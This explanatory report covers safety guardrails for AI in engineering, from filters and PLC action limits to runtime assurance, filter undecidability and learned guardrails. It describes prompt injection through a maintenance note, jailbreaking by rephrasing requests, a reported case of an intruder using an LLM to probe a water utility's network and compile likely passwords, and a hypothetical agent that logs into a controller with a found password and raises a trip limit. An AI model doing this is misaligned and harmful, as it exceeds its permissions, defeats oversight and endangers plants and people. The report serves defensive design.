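# Safety guardrails for AI systems in engineering

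## What guardrails are and what they must stop in engineering

A guardrail is any technical or procedural measure outside an artificial intelligence (AI) model that keeps the model's harmful outputs from taking effect. Guardrails include software that filters text, rules on which files and networks a program can reach, limits on the commands a machine will accept, and steps that people must complete before anyone uses an answer. Engineers now use AI to look up design values, write control programs and help run equipment, and a mistake in that work can burst a pipe or injure a fitter.

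An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content, and most current models learned to do this from data. A large language model (LLM) learned from very large amounts of text and produces text, including program code. An AI system is the model plus everything that makes it usable at work, including the screen, the databases and the software that carries requests in and answers out. An agent is an AI system that can also call tools, run code or send commands to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines agents similarly.

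Definitions of "guardrail" vary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines guardrails as mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before they can affect the real world. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a guide to good machine-learning software practice, also includes checks on inputs, time limits on calls to the model, and governance rules that engineers encode as testable constraints. The broader definition suits engineering better because industrial plants have long relied on permits and signatures as well as valves and switches.

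As an example, a hypothetical water works uses an AI assistant for three jobs. The assistant answers engineers' questions from the works' manuals and drawings. It writes programs for the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves in a repeating cycle. Through the day, it also proposes how much water should flow into a storage tank. Researchers have built similar systems. In *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM reads event schedules and weather reports and sets targets for demand, pressure and tank level. A separate optimiser, trained on a hydraulic simulator, chooses the pump speeds and valve positions. The researchers split the work this way because an LLM may produce commands that are physically impossible or that break operating limits, and may take too long to answer.

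### Five kinds of harmful output

A harmful output is text, code, a design value or a command that could injure people, damage equipment or expose something protected if somebody acted on it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hazard, which is the source of a possible harm, from the harm itself. A wrong pressure on a screen is a hazard, and it does harm only once somebody sets a valve by it. Every guardrail acts after the hazard arises and before the harm occurs.

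The clearest example is a wrong design value. Suppose an engineer asks at what pressure a relief valve should open to protect a main that can bear 100 pounds per square inch (psi), and the assistant answers 10 bar. The main's limit is about 6.9 bar, and a valve set to 10 bar would stay shut until the pressure reached 145 psi. The answer has the right form and a plausible size, so a busy reader could easily accept it. Wen and colleagues consider LLMs poorly suited to producing exact quantities, and they had their model choose among five levels of water demand rather than generate a flow rate.

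A faulty control program can appear to work for a long time. Suppose an AI assistant writes a program that starts the feed pump when the tank runs low and stops it when the level sensor reads full. On an ordinary day, the tank fills and the pump stops. But if the sensor sticks at half full, the program never stops the pump. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark that runs AI-written PLC programs against a simulated plant, scores task completion and safety constraint violations separately. This program could do well on the first score and, if the test included a stuck sensor, badly on the second.

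An unsafe command acts directly on equipment, with no program or drawing in between. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) used data from an experimental water-treatment plant. The operating manual they gave their LLM lists a tank's normal water level as 500 to 800 mm. Above 800 mm an alarm warns of overflow, and above 1,000 mm the situation is an emergency. Their list of commands to reject starts with adding water when the tank is at risk of overflowing.

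Another danger is that agents may take actions nobody authorised. The works' assistant, for example, might have permission only to read alarm histories. While investigating why a pump keeps tripping, it could find a password in an old handover note, log in to the controller and raise the trip limit. Every step would serve the goal it was given. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, trace such behaviour to incomplete instructions or boundaries, which leave an agent room to use routes and tools that people did not anticipate.

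Finally, guardrails must keep dangerous know-how from people who would misuse it. In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey in Mexico and had Claude, a commercial LLM from Anthropic, explore it. According to *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial control security company Dragos, the model identified one server as a gateway towards the plant's controls, picked its single-password login as a promising way in, and compiled lists of likely passwords. The attempt to log in failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the plant. The intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial control, and the model supplied it. Only the model's supplier, not the utility, could have filtered its answers, and the barrier that held was the login on the gateway.

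François and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, and which guardrails can work depends on the kind of harm. A filter for suspicious requests will not prevent an accident that starts with an honest question about a relief valve, and a range check on pressures will not stop an intruder who wants passwords.

### From a request to the pump

Suppose the operator asks the assistant for an overnight inflow to the tank. The request goes to the model with recent level readings and a page or two of the manual. The first guardrail, a filter, can act at this point. A filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model and passes, blocks or flags it. Here, it might reject a level reading of minus 40 mm, or flag a maintenance note in which someone has hidden instructions for the model (prompt injection).

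Access control limits which data, tools and networks an AI system can reach, and software or hardware outside the model enforces those limits. Where a plant enforces them depends on how it arranges its computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places sensors and pumps at level 0, PLCs at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The lower levels are operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. LLMs typically work at the top levels, on data that the plant has exported. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes its readings upwards, through a one-way link where possible, so that an LLM can read a tank's level but cannot send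 commands to the pump.

The model now answers with 90 cubic metres an hour from ten at night until five. A second filter checks the answer, and because the works expects a number here, it can apply strict rules for the unit, format and range. Free-text answers, such as one about relief valves, are much harder to filter. SE-ML recommends sending low-confidence answers to a person or to a fallback, which is a simpler controller, manual mode or safe state that takes over from the AI.

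The operator then carries out a procedural check, a step such as review, approval or sign-off that people must complete before anyone uses an output. The operator knows that a large factory has closed for the holiday, which the data don't show, and enters 70 instead of 90 by hand.

An action limit is a rule or simple controller that sits between the operator's screen and the machinery and blocks or changes commands. In a PLC, it may take only two lines, one capping inflow at 100 cubic metres an hour and the other stopping inflow when the tank is more than 95% full.

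Gopali and colleagues built a more elaborate guardrail. Their LLM proposes ways to drain a tank that is about to overflow, each with a rate and a duration. Each proposal must first meet fixed limits. The rate must be negative, so that water leaves the tank, and no steeper than 60 mm per time step, and the drain must last between 5 and 50 steps. A forecasting model predicts the water level over the next 24 steps, and the software adjusts this forecast for each proposal. If the forecast for step *t* is *y*, the drain rate is *m* and the duration is *d*, the software replaces *y* with *y* + *m*(*t* + 1) while the drain is open and with *y* + *md* afterwards. For example, if the forecast climbs steadily from 900 to 1,040 mm, draining 10 mm per step for 10 steps lowers every value after the drain closes by 100 mm, and the peak falls to 940 mm. The software picks the proposal with the lowest peak,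 or takes no action if none improves on the original forecast.

This arithmetic assumes that water leaves the tank at the commanded rate. If the drain valve sticks, the forecast will show the water level falling when it isn't. Rejecting bad commands also does not always prevent an overflow. In 15 trials with artificial attacks on the data, the system blocked every physically invalid command but prevented a breach of the critical level in only five trials.

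Training a controller well is also not the same as limiting its actions. Wen and colleagues trained their optimiser with a penalty for breaking pressure limits, and in the tests they counted any pressure above 100 psi or below 20 psi as a violation. Their best version still had violation rates of 7.57% at the upper limit and 14.95% at the lower one. The penalty influenced the optimiser's choices, but no separate rule blocked unsafe commands before they reached the pumps.

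When an agent sends its own commands instead of leaving that step to an operator, safety depends more on the checks around the agent. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a monitoring layer for robots that observes perception, planning and control through channels separate from the robot's main software. A "decision gate" and an "action gate" then enforce safety based on what the monitors find. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) points out that some harms become irreversible once an action runs, and doubts that live filtering alone can usually make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. Some of the protection has to come from earlier decisions about network isolation and how people work with the system. For the assistant that found a password in a handover note, a network with no route to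 the controller would have given more protection than any filter on the assistant's text.

### Guardrails and safety training

Unlike these measures, safety training alters the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a set of safeguards "baked into the model parameters", the numbers a model learns from data. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, reward the model for answers people judge helpful and harmless, or train it to refuse harmful requests even when a user tries to trick it. A model trained this way may decline to list default passwords for a PLC, and it has that tendency whichever customer uses it.

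The tendency is not dependable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In engineering, the developer also knows nothing about the particular works, and better training of a general model would not fix that. Whether 90 cubic metres an hour is safe depends on the tank, the season and which pump is out for repair. A limit in the PLC can take account of those things, and it stays in place when the supplier replaces the model with a new version.

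Making the model safer still helps, because a model that seldom produces harmful outputs leaves fewer for the guardrails to stop. Lu and Bengio want both safer models and controls over an agent's tools and access. Industry has also moved towards layered protection. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual layers of input moderation, output monitoring and validation of an agent's actions, and observes that confidence in them rests mainly on testing. For simple action limits, engineers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove that no forbidden command gets through.

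### How often a guardrail fails

The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that a guardrail lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks or flags. Suppose a filter at the works has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the assistant makes 10 harmful proposals and 1,000 harmless ones in a year. The filter lets one harmful proposal through and raises 59 alarms, 50 of them false. An operator who has learned to expect false alarms may dismiss a real one. CISA tells plant operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and warns that alarm errors distract the people who must respond. A stricter setting lowers the miss rate but usually causes more false alarms.

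Designers of protective equipment use another figure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective measure fails when it is needed. A float switch that should stop the pump whenever the tank is full, but sticks one time in a hundred, has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. The figure includes downtime as well as errors of judgement. If a filter recognises every harmful output but is out of service for one week a year, during which outputs pass unchecked, its miss rate in a test would be zero, but its probability of failure on demand would be about 2%.

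Two measures that each fail once in a hundred demands will fail together once in ten thousand only if their failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes two protective measures fail together. For example, the level sensor at the works might stick at half full. The assistant reads the sensor and proposes adding water, and the operator sees the same reading and approves. The action limit in the PLC uses the same sensor, so it lets the command through. The tank overflows even though every guardrail is in working order.

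Definitions of layered protection tend to assume that the layers are independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, and SE-ML also calls for independent checks that must all fail before harm results. But whether safeguards are independent depends on their wiring, power supplies and data sources, and somebody at the plant has to establish that they are. A separate float switch on its own circuit would have stopped the pump.

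### Which controls to prefer

The word "guardrail" may make the job sound simpler than it is. The University of York's *New white paper*, a notice dated 20 December 2024, announced a paper titled *AI Guardrails: Concepts, Models and Methods*. The notice raises the question of whether the popular picture of guardrails is too simple, and points to safety engineering as a source of more specific ways to control risk, especially with general-purpose AI.

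Comparing a text filter with a roadside barrier gives some grounds for doubting that the filter should be called a guardrail, though the name suits the two-line limit in the PLC rather better. A roadside barrier stands at a known bend and stops a car without having to recognise anything, whoever is driving, and engineers can crash cars into it until they know what it withstands. A text filter has to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones in wording that nobody has tested, sometimes while people are trying to get round it.

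Safety engineering has long dealt with other hazards by removing them where possible, containing them by design where not, and relying on warnings and procedures last. For the tank, removing the hazard would mean having a float valve control the inflow and limiting the assistant to answering questions. CISA similarly asks plant owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need, and says LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

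That ranking is less helpful for choosing between a person who reviews the model's outputs and software that monitors its internal calculations for signs of trouble. There is a good case for the person, who can go and look at the tank and may know about the closed factory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current methods for monitoring a model's internal computation lack robustness and reliability. But it also lists limits of human oversight, including automation bias (trusting an automated system without enough scrutiny) and the speed at which people can decide. CISA adds that when AI acts directly on a process, trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Probably no single answer fits every use, because a human check depends on the time available. An operator can properly review an overnight inflow in an hour but can hardly review a valve movement in four seconds.

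SE-ML calls for guardrails to be separate from the model, which would rule out asking the model that wrote a PLC program whether the program is safe. If the model misinterpreted the manual when writing the program, it may well make the same mistake when reviewing it, which is a common-cause failure. Using a different model is some improvement, although models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a separate AI, built to estimate probabilities, that would reject another AI's proposed action when harm seemed too likely. At the water works, the tank can have a simpler second check, a switch that responds to the water and doesn't depend on the model or its manual.

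## What can be proved about filters and action limits

A proof about a guardrail covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test. Engineers would especially like proofs for text filters, because they can test only a tiny share of what an LLM might write. But for many useful policies, a perfect filter cannot exist. Action limits are easier to reason about. A limit on a valve may have only one number to check, and an engineer who knows the valve and the tank well enough can prove that the tank will not overflow.

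### When a perfect filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, set out when a filter can be perfect. They treat an output as any finite string of characters and a policy as the set of strings the filter should block. The filter sees both the prompt and the model's answer, and must decide in finite time. A filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A filter can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but neither would help an engineer with a question about a relief valve.

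A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given string. Amer and colleagues assume a model that can emit every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. They prove that an exact filter exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide the policy, engineers can use it as the filter. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists. To decide whether the policy forbids a string *w*, an algorithm can run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces *w*. This search must end because the model can produce every string. It is needed because an exact filter only has to be right about answers the model can give to a particular prompt. The algorithm then gives the filter *w* and the prompt that led to it. Since the filter is exact,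 it blocks *w* if the policy forbids *w* and passes it otherwise. The search and the filter together therefore decide the policy, so if no algorithm can do that, no exact filter can exist.

This argument applies however the filter works, so a filter that is itself an LLM has the same limit as a list of rules.

Any filter for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it got only finitely many strings wrong, say 50, a programmer could put those strings in a table with the correct verdicts and have the filter check the table first. The filter would then be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. So a sound filter must block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive one must let infinitely many forbidden outputs through. Random choices inside the filter don't help, because it will still give the wrong verdict on some output at least half the time.

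The paper is a preprint, marked version 0.1 and dated 5 November 2026, so it deserves the usual caution, but its central proof is only a few lines long and readers can check it by hand. Much of the mathematics is old. Amer and colleagues describe their results as consequences of theorems that Gödel, Turing and Rice published between 1931 and 1953. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved the corresponding statement for checks on programs in 2006, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. The preprint mainly adds a single account that covers language models and a careful list of cases in which exact enforcement is still possible.

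### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at a maximum length, so the theorem does not apply to them. A length limit leaves finitely many possible outputs, so an exact filter exists in principle, if only as a table with a verdict for each output. But an answer of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 can take 10^2,000 forms, which is too many to list. For an undecidable policy, no general method can build the right filter from the length limit alone. Amer and colleagues note that this does not rule out obtaining an exact filter for a particular capped model, or show that such a filter would need much computation.

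The theorem also gives no lower bound on average error, because a filter can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no model will produce in a thousand years of use. Amer and colleagues describe a filter that passes only the permitted members of a finite set of outputs, where the set accounts for 99.9% of what the model produces in ordinary use. This filter never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in a thousand outputs. Sorting the set correctly is difficult, because no single algorithm can do it for every possible set when the policy is undecidable. A low error rate is therefore possible, but only measurement can establish whether a given filter has one.

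A low average error rate in ordinary use does not rule out large losses when somebody attacks the system. If an attacker makes a share *α* of the requests, gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability *σ* on each, and causes a loss of at least *λ* each time one gets through, then the expected loss per request is at least *ασλ*. With one request in 10,000 from an attacker, a success rate of one half and a loss of £200,000 per success, the expected loss is at least £10 per request, however well the filter does on honest questions. This bound also holds for decidable policies. It is a reason to state an error rate together with the use and the attacker for which it was measured, as Amer and colleagues recommend.

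A plant might respond by making its filter very strict. This often makes sense for an ordinary question-and-answer service, but Amer and colleagues object to assuming that blocking an answer never does harm. A filter that blocks all mention of defeating a safety trip might also block the warning that someone has left a trip defeated. The theorem does not prove that useful warnings are among the blocked outputs, and the preprint doesn't claim that it does, so the people who set the filter would have to check what it blocks.

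### A flow limit, any program and a PLC program

Whether these results matter to an engineer depends on the policy. For example, a rule might limit the inflow to a tank to 0.05 cubic metres per second. Once the answer is a number in a known unit, a filter can compare it with 0.05 and be right every time. Lists of banned phrases are decidable too. But the guarantee covers only the rule as written. If two pumps feed the tank and each receives a permitted command for 0.04, the total inflow is 0.08, which exceeds the limit even though the filter checked each command correctly.

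Programs are much harder to filter. Suppose the works needs a filter that blocks any program that would ever open the drain valve. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules this out for programs in general. No algorithm can decide from a program's text whether it has a given behavioural property, unless every program has that property or none does. Rice's original version covered the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions that programs perform, since a program can open a valve without ever returning a result.

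Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. It follows that no filter can tell, for every program, whether it will open a drain valve. For any program P, an engineer could write a second program that runs P with its commands blocked and then opens the valve. The second program opens the valve if and only if P finishes, so a filter that could always tell whether a program opens the valve would solve the halting problem.

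Running the program instead of reading it can show that it is harmful, but not that it is safe. A tester who waits long enough will see a harmful program open the valve. If nothing has happened after a year, the program may be safe, or it may open the valve later.

Engineers can avoid this difficulty by enforcing a stricter rule that is decidable. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that every program must eventually finish. No check made before a program runs can enforce that policy exactly, but a check can enforce the rule that a program must finish within 100 steps, by trying it for 100 steps on every input it could read in that time. The check will also reject a program that finishes in 101 steps, even though that program satisfies the original policy. Amer and colleagues point out that restricting what programs can compute may also restore decidability, whereas restricting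 how the code is laid out does not.

The halting argument assumes a machine with unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to a PLC, which has a fixed amount. On each cycle, a PLC program uses its memory contents and the latest sensor readings to produce new memory contents and a set of commands. A checker can start from the initial memory contents, try every possible reading in each state it reaches, and record each new state. The number of states is finite, so the checker eventually finds no new ones. If none of the commands produced during this search opens the drain valve, the program will never open it.

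Checking every possible state of a program can take a very long time. A program that stores just four 16-bit numbers has 2^64 possible states, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. Model checkers, the tools that do this work, save much of that time by treating large groups of states together. Even so, a small change to a program, such as an extra timer, can turn a quick check into an impractical one.

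### Stopping commands as they happen

A plant that cannot check a program in advance can still monitor it as it runs. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as a procedure that examines each action just before it happens, along with all the program's earlier actions, and either allows the action or stops the program. An exact monitor, which stops every forbidden action and never stops a permitted one, exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. This is trivial to decide when the forbidden action is a particular command. A monitor can therefore stop any program that is about to issue the "open" command to a drain valve, without ever stopping one that would leave the valve alone, even though no filter can tell from the text of every program whether it will ever open the valve.

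This is a good argument for putting an AI agent's strict guardrail at the equipment. The action limit in the PLC works without interpreting the agent's plan or the conversation that led to it.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Such a monitor can keep a pump from starting against a closed outlet, but it cannot make the pump start when the town needs water. Schneider also showed that several monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, so engineers can write one small rule for each hazard. A rule can also depend on what has already happened. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor only has to keep track of whether the program has read one. A chemical plant could use the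 same form of rule to forbid opening a drain once dosing has begun.

Hamlen and colleagues later found that Schneider's description was an upper limit, because it included some policies that no real monitor can enforce. They also compared monitors with checks made before the program runs, and monitors are not better in every respect. An advance check finds the fault before anything has moved, while a monitor may find it halfway through a job. If the program has just stopped one pump to start another, stopping the program at that point leaves the town with neither pump running.

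The guarantee holds only if the monitor receives every relevant action and can stop the program, and the program cannot alter the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have several ways to do the forbidden thing, some deep in the system, and that the rule has to cover them all. At a water works, a laptop port on the pump drive could be one of these. If an agent can log in to the controller and raise the trip limit, the proof no longer applies, because the agent can change the rule it is supposed to obey.

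A monitor on the system's actions also doesn't help when the harm comes from text the system delivers. Saving a file is an ordinary action, but if the file contains a faulty PLC program, the monitor would have to solve the same undecidable problem as a filter to stop the delivery. A monitor between the program and the valve it controls can still block unsafe commands.

Physical processes can continue after a monitor stops the program controlling them, a problem that software mostly avoids. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. No monitor that works by stopping programs can enforce it, because "the passage of time cannot be stopped". Similarly, a tank with an open inlet valve keeps filling after a monitor stops its control program. Amer and colleagues note that monitors that can insert their own actions enforce a larger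 class of policies. A tank needs a monitor of this kind, one that can send a "close" command early enough for the valve to close before the water reaches the limit.

### Handing the tank to a simpler controller

To work out what "early enough" means, engineers start from a safe set, which is a set of states chosen so that a suitable controller can keep the system inside it forever. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* contrasts this with the usual practice of judging outputs one at a time. A tank's state, for example, includes its level and valve position. A level of 3.9 m may be safe with the valve shut, but too high for any controller to keep the tank safe if the valve is wide open.

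The AI can then run the tank for as long as the state stays well inside the safe set. A monitor checks the state at intervals and hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified if the state gets too close to the edge of the set. This is called runtime assurance, and the version with a high-performance controller, a verified one and a switch between them is called the Simplex architecture. Aircraft can also use runtime assurance, with an automatic limit that takes over near the ground. The approach is attractive because the proof needs no assumptions about the AI. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule, and they can treat the AI as if it always sent the worst command the equipment would accept.

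The switching rule can be worked out with arithmetic. For example, suppose a small tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and a level limit of 4.0 m. An action limit caps the inflow at 0.05 cubic metres per second, so the level rises by at most 0.005 m per second, even with no outflow. The monitor reads the level every 60 seconds, the valve takes 30 seconds to close, and the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.05 m either way. The verified controller only closes the valve.

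In the worst case, the AI fills the tank at full flow and the monitor has just decided to leave it in control. The level can rise by 0.30 m before the next check. It can rise by another 0.15 m while the valve closes, assuming cautiously that full flow continues until the valve is shut. Sensor error adds 0.05 m. The total is 0.50 m, so the AI must lose control at any reading above 3.50 m.

A reading of exactly 3.50 m shows that the margin is just enough. The true level might be 3.55 m. A minute later it has reached 3.85 m, and the monitor orders the valve to close. The water stops rising at 4.00 m.

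The calculation also shows how much usable capacity the AI loses to each part of the equipment. The AI cannot use the top half metre of the tank, which holds 5 of the tank's 40 cubic metres. If the monitor checked every 10 seconds instead of every 60, the rise between checks would fall to 0.05 m and the AI could keep control up to 3.75 m.

If the valve is old and actually takes 120 seconds to close, the level at the "close" command is still 3.85 m in the worst case, but it then rises by 0.60 m to 4.45 m. Even if the flow tapers off steadily as the valve closes, the water reaches 4.15 m. The arithmetic is correct and the switch works, but the proof was for a valve that closes in 30 seconds. With the true closing time, the AI would have had to hand over control above 3.05 m.

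So the guarantee is only as good as the plant model, the description of how the equipment behaves. Timing the valve could improve the guarantee more than further mathematics would, and the measurement would need repeating as the valve ages. The model can also omit inflows, such as rain through an open hatch or a second inlet connected by a contractor. Closing the valve counts as safe only because the example ignores what happens when a tank runs dry. If the tank also supplies a hospital, the safe set needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the simple controller must respect both.

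### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch is a blunt instrument. At a reading of 3.49 m the AI has full control of the tank, and at 3.51 m it has none. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the tank, with level *L* in metres, engineers could use the remaining height:

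*h* = 4.0 − *L*

They then permit only those commands that satisfy the inequality

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that they choose. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to how much of it is left. If the inequality always holds, a margin that starts at *h*₀ is still at least *h*₀e^(−*αt*) after *t* seconds, and that number never falls below zero.

With a net inflow of *q* into a tank of area *A*, the margin changes at a rate of −*q*/*A*. The inequality becomes

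*q* ≤ *αA*(4.0 − *L*)

For the tank of 10 square metres and *α* = 0.005 per second, this allows the full 0.05 cubic metres per second at a level of 3.0 m, half at 3.5 m and a tenth at 3.9 m.

Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the guardrail picks the one closest to the AI's command. Engineers usually write this as minimising (*u* − *u*_AI)², where *u*_AI is the AI's command and *u* is the command sent to the equipment. At a level of 3.5 m, a command of 0.02 goes through unchanged, but the guardrail reduces a command of 0.04 to 0.025. For one valve, this amounts to a cap that falls as the tank fills. For a network with a dozen pumps, a computer has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and the solution may be to turn three pumps down slightly instead of stopping one.

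This proof also needs a plant model, and its basic form assumes that the valve responds instantly and the controller acts continuously. Checking every 60 seconds is still enough here. At 3.5 m, an inflow of 0.025 raises the level to 3.65 m by the next check, when the guardrail lowers the cap. If the checks came every 300 seconds, the same permitted flow would raise the level by 0.75 m, to 4.25 m. A slow valve and an imprecise sensor require further allowances, as they did with the switch.

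At every moment, there must also be a command that satisfies the inequality. This tank meets that condition because closing the valve stops the inflow. No command can stop the inflow to a storm basin that fills from the street, so a big enough storm would make it overflow whatever the choice of *α*.

### Limits that a model learns in a simulator

The safe set for a tank takes only a line or two of algebra, but writing one down is much harder for an LLM agent that reads a text description of its surroundings and replies in text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tried to learn one instead in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that they made by fine-tuning a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters.

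They begin with a margin, the distance from failure, which for the tank would again be 4.0 − *L*. The value of a state is then the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its very best from now on:

*V* = max over policies (min over time of the margin)

The safe set consists of the states where *V* is at least zero. With the 30-second valve wide open and the level at 3.90 m, the current margin is 0.10 m. But even if the controller orders the valve to close at once, the level will reach 4.05 m. *V* is therefore −0.05 m, and the controller can no longer keep the level within the limit. A guardrail that checks only the current margin will raise the alarm too late.

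Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for an agent that works in text, so Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to train ReGuard to estimate a score *Q* for each action. Roughly, the score is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best score available from there on. A discount factor gives some extra weight to the immediate margin, because without it the repeated updates might never settle. After training, ReGuard lets the agent's action through if the score is positive and otherwise substitutes its own best action. ReGuard is a safety filter in the control engineer's sense, but the proof no longer applies because the scores are estimates.

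The first and main test was a simple driving simulation in which the guardrail itself had to steer a car past obstacles to a goal. It received only a written description of the car's position and surroundings, and at each step it chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained one guardrail with access to the car's true position and two that learned from verdicts on single actions. They also gave the task to several general LLMs without training them.

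| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, verdicts derived from the true position | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, verdicts from an LLM | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

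ReGuard did far better than the untrained LLMs, but those dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results are little evidence about newer models. It did not beat the guardrail that learned from accurate verdicts on single actions. Pandya and colleagues consider such verdicts unrealistic because they depend on knowing the true state and the right response to it. That is fair for an agent on the open internet, but a plant with a simulator good enough to train ReGuard might be able to produce the verdicts too.

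The same test showed that ReGuard's predictions of whether it could rescue the car were too optimistic. It had flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempt failed.

Pandya and colleagues then let three Llama models of different sizes drive, with the guardrail stepping in only when it predicted a failure. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three, without being retrained for each. They compared it with Llama Guard, a well-known filter, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That filter had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, an option that a real car at speed doesn't have. Its cars reached the goal no more often than unguarded ones.

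Giving the filter a better recovery method, even the one that had reached 81.9% on its own, made little difference, because the filter checked one step ahead and triggered recovery when the crash was already unavoidable. A monitor has to trigger early enough for its particular fallback to work. In the tank, the 3.50 m threshold is right only for a fallback that closes the valve in 30 seconds.

The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. In a simulated shop, an agent had to bring a basket under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. There were only eight starting baskets. ReGuard succeeded with seven (87.5%) and its untrained base model with five (62.5%), but GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any training for the task.

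In the last task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another LLM. When it advised only at moments of danger, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard intervened at 62% and 72% of the steps respectively, which a human driver might not tolerate for long. The researchers also gave ReGuard the correct steering choice each time, so the task mainly tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it knew what to do.

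A failure rate of 18.8% would be far too high for a last line of defence in engineering, and the tank's few lines of arithmetic do better. A learned limit might be useful in front of such a rule when a system has so many interacting parts that nobody can write down the safe set. It would still need a simulator that reliably shows when an action leads to harm, and Pandya and colleagues say many fields lack one. Their guardrail also learns a single definition of failure, so a plant that lowered its limit from 4.0 m to 3.8 m might have to retrain it. If the simulator closed its valve in 30 seconds while the real one took 120, the guardrail would learn to intervene too late, and tests in that simulator would not reveal the problem.

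## Tests of input and output filters

Unlike with a limit on a valve, engineers can rarely prove how well a filter on free text will work, so they have to test it. They need harmful examples to count the misses and harmless ones to count the false alarms.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filter is a list of words and patterns. Software checks each request or answer against the list and blocks any that match. The water works might list the names of its password files and a pattern that matches any network address. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a filter has to run every time somebody uses the system, which favours cheap, fast methods such as word lists. They add that one set of filters can serve many products.

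Format rules check whether an answer has the required form. If the answer should be a pressure, a rule can require a number, the unit "bar" and a value between 0 and 16. Such a rule works without interpreting sentences, but it is useless when the answer has to be a paragraph.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. Many current classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained further for this task. A guard model normally replies with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) turned these verdicts into scores by using the probability the guard model gave to the verdict word.

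*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained classifiers to filter a model's input and output. They started from a "constitution", a plain-English list of forbidden and permitted topics. An LLM wrote questions and answers on each topic, software rewrote them in other languages and styles, and the classifiers learned from the labelled results. In the chemical weapons version, the permitted topics include the chemistry of water purification. Leaving out the examples of permitted topics made the classifiers much worse. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer again after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a limit.

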